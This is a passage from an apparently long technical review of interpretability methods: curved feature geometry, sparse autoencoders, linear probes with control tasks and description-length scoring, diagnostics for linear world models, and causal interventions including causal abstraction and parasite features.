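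The bending probably helps the model distinguish neighbouring character counts without very large activation vectors. A straight line would have to be long to keep 40 and 41 characters clearly apart, so some of its vectors would be very large. A curve that winds through several dimensions can separate them while staying near the centre.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions and found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. These results are evidence that the model uses the curve to count. But the curve has no obvious border between 41 and 42, so it may make little sense to ask where the feature for 41 ends.

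The exact shape of the curve may matter less than the account suggests. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes several ways of fine-tuning a language model to break lines. Training directly on the task gave an average error of 4.6 characters, while training one layer to follow an idealised helix gave 7.3. Direct training apparently made the model better at the task without bringing that layer much closer to the ideal geometry. Over counts from 20 to 300, the R² for that match was 0.19, compared with 0.18 for the original model.

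### How dictionaries cut up a curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle, such as one formed by the days of the week, in more than one way. Because its activations cannot be negative, it could use four units, one for each direction along two axes of the plane. At most two of them would be active for any day. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*, because a small fixed group of units spans the whole shape. The autoencoder could instead learn seven units, one for each day, which they call *tiling* because each unit covers one part of the shape.

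The penalty on activation favours tiling when the dictionary has room for seven units. If the circle has a radius of 1, the four units need a total activation of |cos θ| + |sin θ| for a day at angle θ, which averages about 1.27 over the seven days. Using a separate unit for each day also gives a perfect reconstruction, but needs a total activation of only 1.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Autoencoders that could use about four units at a time captured the shapes best. With fewer, the units broke the shapes into pieces. With more, many redundant units became active for the same point, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*.

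In Llama, the five types of autoencoder tested mostly produced dilution, using far more units to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions. Some units responded to a single day. Among the units that responded to years, some tracked the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. The units' combined activity preserved the geometry, which no single unit revealed.

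A researcher who looked only at the unit for Tuesday would think the feature ends where Wednesday begins. On the circular account, that border comes from the dictionary, and a wider dictionary could put a new border in the middle of Tuesday. This would help explain why units split as dictionaries grow and why repeated runs give different results, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane. On the rival account, the border between Tuesday and Wednesday is real, and a good dictionary should find the seven units.

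To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues group units by when they are active. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it is not. They fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢ sᵢ ),

where bᵢ accounts for how often unit i is active overall and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two units once the others are taken into account. A strongly positive J means that two units tend to be active together, as in capture. A strongly negative J means that they exclude each other, as the units for different days do. Either one is a sign that they may belong to the same shape.

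In a small test, this method correctly grouped nine units for colours, days and temperatures, while comparing the units' directions did not. It also found a group of units in a whole dictionary that seemed to represent degrees of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still describe the method as a workaround, because units that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

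### Regions between anchor points

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, bring Gärdenfors's convex regions back as a hypothesis about a whole activation space. They studied DINOv2 and propose that the network places each image patch by mixing a few anchor points, or *archetypes*. A patch of a rabbit's coat might lie near "rabbit" among the animals, near "brown" among the colours and near "fluffy" among the textures. Its activation vector is the sum of these positions:

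h = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, and only a few groups contribute to any one patch. Within each of these groups, the weights zᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, which lies in the convex region between them. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their *Minkowski sum*, which is why Fel and colleagues call this the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*.

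The idea has some basis in how transformers work. An attention head gives every patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the patches. Several heads do this at once, and the layer adds up their outputs. Attention therefore produces sums of convex mixtures, but the vectors being averaged change from one image to the next, so the corners of the mixtures need not be fixed landmarks such as "brown". Other parts of the network also add to the activation vectors, and their contributions aren't restricted to such mixtures.

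If the hypothesis is right, a direction followed too far leaves the concept. Suppose a colour region has corners for white and brown, and a researcher moves an activation vector from white by t times the difference between them:

h = white + t(brown − white).

At t = 1 the vector reaches brown. At t = 2 it has gone past brown by the distance between white and brown, to a point that no image may ever produce. A linear readout along this direction still keeps rising, which would be interpreted as more and more brown. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering a model often stops working or backfires when researchers push too hard. They recommend moving towards an archetype and stopping when the vector reaches it.

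Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it is fairly weak. They show that straight lines between the activation vectors of two patches quickly leave the area where real vectors lie, while paths through nearest neighbours stay close to it. But those paths consist of steps between real vectors, so they almost have to stay close. They also show that mixtures of only ten archetypes per image can reconstruct the image's patches as well as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 units. This is more impressive, since mixtures cannot go outside the region between their archetypes. But the comparison is biased towards the archetypes, because they are fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images.

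The hypothesis would also make features harder to identify. Even if researchers knew the exact shape of the activation space, they could not always work out which regions had been added to produce it. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions (two groups of three archetypes), but also of three line segments (three groups of two). Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers to find out which regions the network added.

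## Testing a representation by reading properties out of it

With a linear probe, researchers can test for a feature without first working out the shape of the region that carries it.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for horns, a researcher labels a few thousand photographs, runs the finished network on them and records one layer's activation vector h for each. The probe is

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b).

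The researcher fits W and b to most of the photographs by minimising cross-entropy, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining photographs. For a quantity such as horn length, the probe is a linear regression, usually scored by R², the share of the variance it explains. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so a poor score cannot result from training getting stuck in a local minimum.

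A good probe score shows that a weighted sum of the probed layer's neurons predicts the label on inputs like the ones tested. Shi and colleagues place this near the bottom of their scale of claims about features, because claims near the top also require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. A bad score shows even less. *Excess Separability* (2026), drawing on Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), treats it as weak evidence that the property is absent, since the property might still be readable from another layer or with a nonlinear probe.

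A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed an existing network trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Probes for a disc's colour were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in one of the middle layers. Colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so a linear probe can read ownership from a layer but not necessarily colour. A researcher who probed only for colour might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

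### Control tasks with random labels

In the late 2010s, many researchers who studied language models used small neural networks as probes, in case the models encoded grammar nonlinearly. High accuracy could then mean either that the probed layer encoded grammar or that the probe had learned the grammar from its training labels and used the layer only to identify each word.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the representation encodes or what the probe learned in training. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's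 *selectivity* is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 neurons improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 percentage points, but it made the probe much better at memorising. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

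Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes it easier to identify the word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a layer cannot encode random tags. The objection seems fair, because a layer that identifies the word also determines its tag, whether real or random. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, but not that it did so on the real task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat probing as estimating mutual information and reject the usual preference for simple probes. A stronger probe gives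 a better estimate of how much information a layer contains, but this estimate cannot show what the network contributed, because the data processing inequality means that no layer has more information about the tags than the sentence itself. A simple probe at least measures whether the information is in an easily usable form.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control.

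### Scoring by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose two people have the same activation vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for p = 0.99.

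The sender starts with a small block of labels and no probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a layer represents grammar in a simple form, the probe predicts well after a few examples and L is small. In a second version of the method, the sender transmits the probe's weights as well. The two versions gave similar results.

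On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%). But the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description length for all ten.

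This result is less impressive than it sounds, because random tags contain no pattern to learn and would take more bits to send with almost any layer that identifies words. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is more informative, because the labels stay the same. In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomised all the weights above them. Sending the part-of-speech tags took 462,000 bits with the word vectors alone, 294,000 with the first randomised layer and 192,000 with the first trained layer. The randomised layer therefore achieved more than half of the trained layer's reduction.

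### Why random networks are readable

A linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, even with enough held-out data to rule out memorisation. Each neuron in a random layer computes some arbitrary nonlinear function ψ(x) of the input. Suppose that a property z(x) equals a weighted average over all the neurons that could have been drawn,

z(x) = E[β ψ(x)],

where β is the weight for each possible neuron. Many smooth functions of the input have this form. A layer of d random neurons is a sample from this population, and a readout that gives each neuron the weight β/d computes the sample average. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

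Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this argument to prove that a wide enough random layer has an accurate linear readout for any such property. If no neuron's value exceeds B in size and the average of β² is at most S² for each of k properties, the expected total squared error is at most

kB²S² / d.

The same neurons work for every property, and only the readout weights differ. But S² may be enormous for a complicated property, so the theorem doesn't show that a random layer of ordinary width would be enough to detect horns in photographs.

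### A stricter standard than readability

Kutluozen and colleagues call a layer a *linear world model* of a set of latent factors if those factors account for most of what varies in the layer. In their definition,

h(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + e(x),

where z̃ contains the factors after rescaling to mean zero, variance one and no correlation, μ is a constant vector, and e is a remainder uncorrelated with the factors. The average squared length of e must be at most σ²‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the total variance that the factors contribute. A small σ² means that the layer is close to a flat, stretched copy of the factors.

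Suppose two of the 16 neurons in the animal classifier's layer encode horn length and coat darkness. The other 14 encode unrelated information, and every neuron has the same variance. A linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, but the factors explain only 2/16, or 12.5%, of the layer's variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to distinguish such a layer from a linear world model. *Reverse predictivity* runs the probe backwards and predicts the activation vector from the factors:

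R²_rev = 1 − E|h − W_rev z − μ|² / E|h − E[h]|².

Here W_rev and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants. With r independent factors, the prediction varies in at most r dimensions, so the score cannot exceed

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the layer's principal components, from largest to smallest. Dividing R²_rev by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

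*Spectral concentration* measures whether the factors account for the layer's main directions of variation:

SC = (R²₁ + … + R²_r) / r,

where R²ᵢ is the share of the variance of principal component i that a linear function of the factors explains. This gives each of the top r components equal weight, however much variance it has.

The third diagnostic is transfer. A researcher trains a probe on pictures in one visual style, tests it on pictures in another, and calculates the correlation between predicted and true values,

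ρ = corr(ẑ, z).

A linear world model with a small σ² should do well on all three, so a low score can rule one out. Other representations may also do well, so a high score is not proof of one.

### Equal probe scores with different representations

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the diagnostics on artificial data with two factors. They used random cosine functions to turn each pair of factor values into 256 numbers, which they fed to a ReLU network. Untrained networks had an almost perfect forward score, which is the R² of an ordinary linear probe, once they were about 100 neurons wide, but their reverse score levelled off near 0.2.

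They also trained networks to report the two factors. With 1,024 neurons, the forward score was 1.000 with or without weight decay, but the reverse score was 0.99 with it and 0.78 without. They attribute this difference to the large readout weights needed to read a factor from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalises those weights, so training tends to put the factors in the directions that vary most. The networks without weight decay kept more variation that the readout didn't need, like the remainder ν(z) in Zhou and Klindt's theorem.

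The other diagnostics distinguished the networks less well at large widths. At 1,024 neurons, untrained networks had a spectral concentration of 0.71. In this simulation's version of the transfer test, probes fitted on those networks still explained 89% of the variance for factor values outside the fitting range.

### Six vision transformers

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals and rendered them in two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. They probed six vision transformers for the 12 coordinates that give the positions of the people and animals. Each cell gives the result for the trained model, then for an untrained model of the same design:

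| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
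| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The trained models did much better than the untrained ones on nearly every measure, but none came close to a linear world model. Positions were slightly easier to read from the larger DINOv3 models, but accounted for a smaller share of those models' variance. On photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained models.

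Kutluozen and colleagues also applied the diagnostics to the raw pixels of the drawn scenes, reduced to 32 by 32. The forward score was 0.995 and the reverse score reached 42% of its ceiling, both higher than any model's in the table. So the table does not show that training organised the scenes around positions. The untrained transformers may have scrambled information that was easy to read from the pixels, and training may have preserved or restored part of it. Transfer between styles is better evidence of learning for most of the models, though not for CLIP, whose untrained version transferred almost as well as the trained one.

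Kutluozen and colleagues warn that low scores can also mislead, because a network can represent a factor faithfully along a curve and still score badly. Suppose a layer represents only hue, as a point on a circle, and all hues are equally common. If the researcher describes hue as a single angle between −180 and 180 degrees, a linear function of that angle can explain only 3/π², or about 30%, of the layer's variance. Using the sine and cosine of the angle instead raises this to 100%. In an experiment on simple rendered objects, the choice of description changed which model scored higher. The untrained DINOv3 base model's reverse score was 0.56 higher than the trained model's when the researchers described cyclic factors by sine and cosine, but 0.08 lower when they numbered the values in order.

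Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also depend on variance, so they tend to miss rare features. A feature of fixed strength present in one input in a thousand adds only about a thousandth of its squared strength to the variance, even if the network depends on it whenever it appears. A feature can be real without dominating a layer, and Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose models to be linear world models. Their results are a better argument against treating a probe's direction as one of the main axes along which a network organises its inputs than against the feature being real.

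### Combinations that no one trained the network to compute

Random weights make combinations of features readable as well. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the expression

½ [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". The two neurons with a plus sign weight the inputs with the same sign, and the two with a minus sign weight them with opposite signs. In a wide random layer, any pair of inputs has weights of the same sign in about half the neurons and opposite signs in the rest. Adding up the first group, subtracting the second and rescaling gives nearly the same result.

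*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for every pair of inputs at once if only a few inputs are active at a time. The other active inputs add noise, which shrinks roughly as 1/√d for a layer of d neurons. With a thousand inputs, the same random neurons can be used for all 499,500 pairs.

A probe for "horned and brown" might therefore succeed even though the network does not use the combination. The XOR of two features is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ and x₂), so it becomes readable too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's 2024 finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. Controls with random labels would not reveal the problem, because a probe can read the combination on new inputs but cannot read random labels. Probing an untrained network of the same design could reveal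 it.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that this result is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit on how many features a network can compute, because the two concern different resources. Adler and Shavit's limit comes from the number of weights, and the readout for all the pairs has a very large weight matrix of its own. In a probing experiment, the researcher uses labels to fit those readout weights, so part of the computation happens in the probe even when the probe is linear.

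High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the next layer can use what the probe reads. A flat boundary may divide horned from hornless animals perfectly while leaving only a tiny gap between them. Hänni and colleagues prove that if two features are separated this weakly, a further layer may be unable to make their combination readable. They therefore require a readout r to stay within a small error of the true value f(x) on every input,

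|r·h(x) − f(x)| < ε.

### New combinations of familiar features

A probe can also be perfect on its test data and fail when familiar features appear in a new combination. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents horns, fence posts and snow along directions at 120 degrees to one another, with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1. The researcher has photographs of horns with fence posts and of fence posts with snow, but none of horns with snow. A readout that ignores fence posts and gives the correct strength for horns must respond to snow with −1:

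reading = z₁ − z₃.

With a threshold of 0.5, this readout correctly identifies whether z₁ is above 0.5 in every available photograph. The reading equals z₁ in photographs without snow and is negative in those with snow but no horns. But a photograph with strong horns and strong snow gives a reading near 0, so the readout misses the horns. If the strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, it detects strong horns in only a quarter of the snowy photographs that have them. A search for the smallest non-negative code, as in compressed sensing, classifies these photographs correctly.

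Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 latent factors in superposition. They withheld certain combinations of factors from training, then used those combinations to test whether each method could tell if one factor was above 0.5. *Sparse coding*, which searches for the best code separately for each input, was right about 97% of the time at every size when given the true directions. When it had to learn the directions from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more factors, it learned the directions poorly and was less accurate than the probe.

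Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. Replacing their encoders with a search made little difference because the learned directions were wrong. Engels and colleagues had also gained little from a better encoder. More training data helped the sparse coding method learn its directions but did not close the gap for the autoencoders.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Sparse coding with learned directions averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and a TopK autoencoder 94.6%. These differences are small, and the test texts included no deliberately withheld combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds such combinations in natural text, so the evidence for the larger failures comes only from artificial data.

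## Testing a feature by changing it

A linear probe can read a property that the network ignores, like the fence posts in Sevetlidis's construction. To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activation vector during a run, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls it a fundamental insight of causal reasoning that isolating a cause requires systematically varying parts of the model and studying the effects.

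### Removal, addition and exchange

Let v be a direction of length one that supposedly represents horns, so that v·h is the reading for horns. *Removal* sets this reading to zero:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

If the network uses the direction to recognise cows, removing it should lower the cow score for horned cows and hardly change the score for hornless animals. A reading of zero may be unusual, so researchers often substitute the average reading, as Gao and colleagues did for the units outside their circuits. If removal changes nothing, the network may not use the direction, or it may also store the information elsewhere.

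*Addition* pushes the vector along the direction by a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αv.

The network should then treat a hornless cow as if it had horns. This test is easy to pass because almost any direction that later layers use will change the output if α is large enough. A large α may also produce an activation vector that no photograph would produce.

*Exchange* replaces the reading from one input (the base) with the reading from another (the source):

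h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

If the base is a hornless cow and the source is a horned goat, the network should now respond as it would to a horned cow, not a goat. This prediction is more specific than the other two. The new reading also comes from a real photograph, although its combination with the rest of the vector may still be unnatural.

All three changes can also alter the readings of other features, and the size of these side effects measures how well the target feature is separated. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) divides the change in the target feature by the average absolute change in the others and calls the ratio *specificity*. For three features at 120 degrees in a plane, the specificity is 2, because each other reading changes by half as much as the target. If the directions were at right angles, the other readings would not change and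 the specificity would be infinite. Haider and colleagues' range-based erasure relied on a similar comparison between the erased concept and the rest.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that, in a model whose activation vectors are sparse sums of features, changing one feature distorts the output only slightly if the feature directions are almost at right angles. The effect of a change may still depend on the context, and the effect of changing a dictionary unit on later layers cannot be predicted from what activates the unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how similar the effects of changing one unit are across different texts.

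### Concept activation vectors

An early test of this kind was TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. The direction v that divides examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random images is the *concept activation vector*. TCAV calculates how fast a class score, such as the one for zebras, rises along that direction:

S(x) = ∇score(h)·v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random images and kept only the concepts whose scores differed reliably from those of random directions.

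The slope S measures the effect of an addition with α close to zero, so it may not predict the effect of a larger change. In the XOR network, the output for the input (0.4, 0.5) is 0.9, and it rises as x₁ increases slightly. But adding 1 to x₁ moves the input past the ridge, and the output falls to 0.1.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole hypothesis about how a network computes its answer, whereas TCAV tests one concept at a time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for explaining networks by simpler algorithms. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, maps each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

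Suppose a network receives four items and must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

L = (first item equals second), R = (third item equals fourth), answer = (L equals R).

In the base input (A, A, B, C), L is true and R is false. In the source input (D, E, F, F), L is false and R is true. The answer to both is "false". If L in the base run takes its value from the source run, both variables are false and the answer becomes "true". The network should also switch to "true" when the researcher makes the same replacement in the part that is supposed to carry L. The network could not pass this test by copying its answer from either run, because both were "false".

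The map is an invertible function φ that turns an activation vector into a list of coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to L. The exchange takes those coordinates from the source and the others from the base, then applies φ⁻¹ to recover an activation vector. The variables are groups of neurons if φ leaves the vector unchanged, and directions or subspaces if φ is a rotation. *Distributed alignment search* trains φ so that the network's answers after exchanges match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the share of matching answers on new pairs of inputs.

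Agreement of this kind does not by itself show where each variable is in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network.

### Any network can match any algorithm

The test depends heavily on which functions φ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

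- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption if their weights are real numbers of unlimited precision. The two hidden neurons of the XOR network violate it because they map (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point.

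The assumptions suggest how such a match is possible. Since every input has its own activation vector, the vector determines the input, and φ can compute the algorithm's variable from it and write that variable into the chosen coordinates. After an exchange, φ⁻¹ can map the new combination to any activation vector that produces the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

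A network that meets the assumptions can be matched to an absurd algorithm for classifying animals. The algorithm records whether the brightness of the top-left pixel is an even number. If that record still agrees with the photograph at the end, the algorithm gives the network's usual answer, and otherwise it answers "dog". The match is possible even if the network has never used whether any pixel's brightness is even.

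Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned. They trained small networks on the task with four items, using three layers of 16 neurons. When φ was a rotation, the match with L and R got much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that these variables belong to the earlier layers. A flexible nonlinear φ matched almost perfectly at every layer, so its results did not tie the variables to particular layers. In an untrained network, the most flexible φ still scored over 80%. But the match with an algorithm that only copies the first item into a variable stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to match this algorithm, so a map that exists in theory may still be hard to find.

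They also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names reappear. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Rotations came close to perfect only by the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

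The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when the names were absent from their training data. A map that had found a general variable for name order should work with any names, so this suggests the maps had memorised something about particular names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, though it doesn't settle how flexible a map should be.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed this problem for probes, and interventions have it too. A map restricted to rotations may miss a variable that the network represents along a curve, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network doesn't have. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there are clear examples in small recurrent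 networks. This makes linear maps a reasonable default, but it is weak evidence that nonlinear variables are rare, because researchers have mostly searched with linear maps.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting φ to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with one extra neuron, whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

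Let g be the value of the extra neuron and s the reading that controls the verb, which is plural if s is above zero. Suppose "the man" gives (g, s) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both correctly get a singular verb. With "the man" as the base, we exchange the reading along the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (1, 1)/√2. The readings differ by √2, so the exchange adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 0.5), which makes the verb plural. This makes it look as if gender controls the verb, even though the model never uses gender to choose it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*, and they prove that linear maps can produce one whenever the two directions exist and the activation vectors are far enough apart.

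They then produced one in Pythia 1B, an ordinary language model. Their map was a rotation followed by any invertible linear map of two coordinates. After training, exchanges between masculine and feminine subjects strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The second case is a feature that researchers might actually expect to find. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it could have an internal variable for carrying the one. The trained map found a plane where exchanges changed the answer by ten, as exchanging a carry variable should. But removing the plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The plane was apparently not necessary for producing the answer, even though changing it was enough to control the answer.

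A plot of the plane showed a second warning sign. For a genuine feature of grammatical number, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the two parasitic cases, the sentences differ along one direction while the output changes along a perpendicular one. The plot is a helpful check because it lets readers compare the effect of an exchange with how real inputs differ.

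The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but *Parasite Features* defines that term only informally. Grammar makes it obvious that gender and verb number are independent, but nothing comparable settles the question for carrying in addition. The removal result is not conclusive either, because a model may compensate for a missing part. In response to an earlier argument by Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had objected that a faithful representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. An exchange that involves an ignored direction is therefore not automatically misleading.

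### Variance and effect

Methods that try to explain most of a layer's variance can miss the part that matters most for a particular output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found an example in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated a direction, called a *lens vector*, for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. A lens vector describes how small changes to the layer affect the model's tendency to produce that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts.

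They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they exchanged the chosen item with another. If V contains the lens vectors for soccer and rugby as its two columns, the exchange is

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V, c is a pair of coordinates for the two sports, and σ swaps them. The rest of the activation vector stays the same. After the exchange, the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. Over 14 categories, the substituted item reached the model's five likeliest outputs in 88% of trials, although it had never been among the top ten before.

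To test whether other representations of the same concept would work as well, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation vector for a request to talk about the concept and subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a non-negative combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Swapping one concept for another along this component put the second concept in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer and position, swapping the remainder had no effect, so its small effect had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into those coordinates.

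All the changes in this experiment were the same size. A component with 6% to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so equalising the sizes enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore measure effects per unit of length, not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. When asked whether it noticed an implanted thought, the model rarely reported the concept from the remainder, even when the researchers made that part several times stronger.

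The result also concerns only what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens vectors for their effect on output words, so the vectors were likely to have some advantage in naming a concept. The remainder may matter for other tasks. For example, the model continued a passage in the correct tense even though the word "past" was not among the top lens readings, so it used the tense without representing it in this form.

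### A matched unit that never activates

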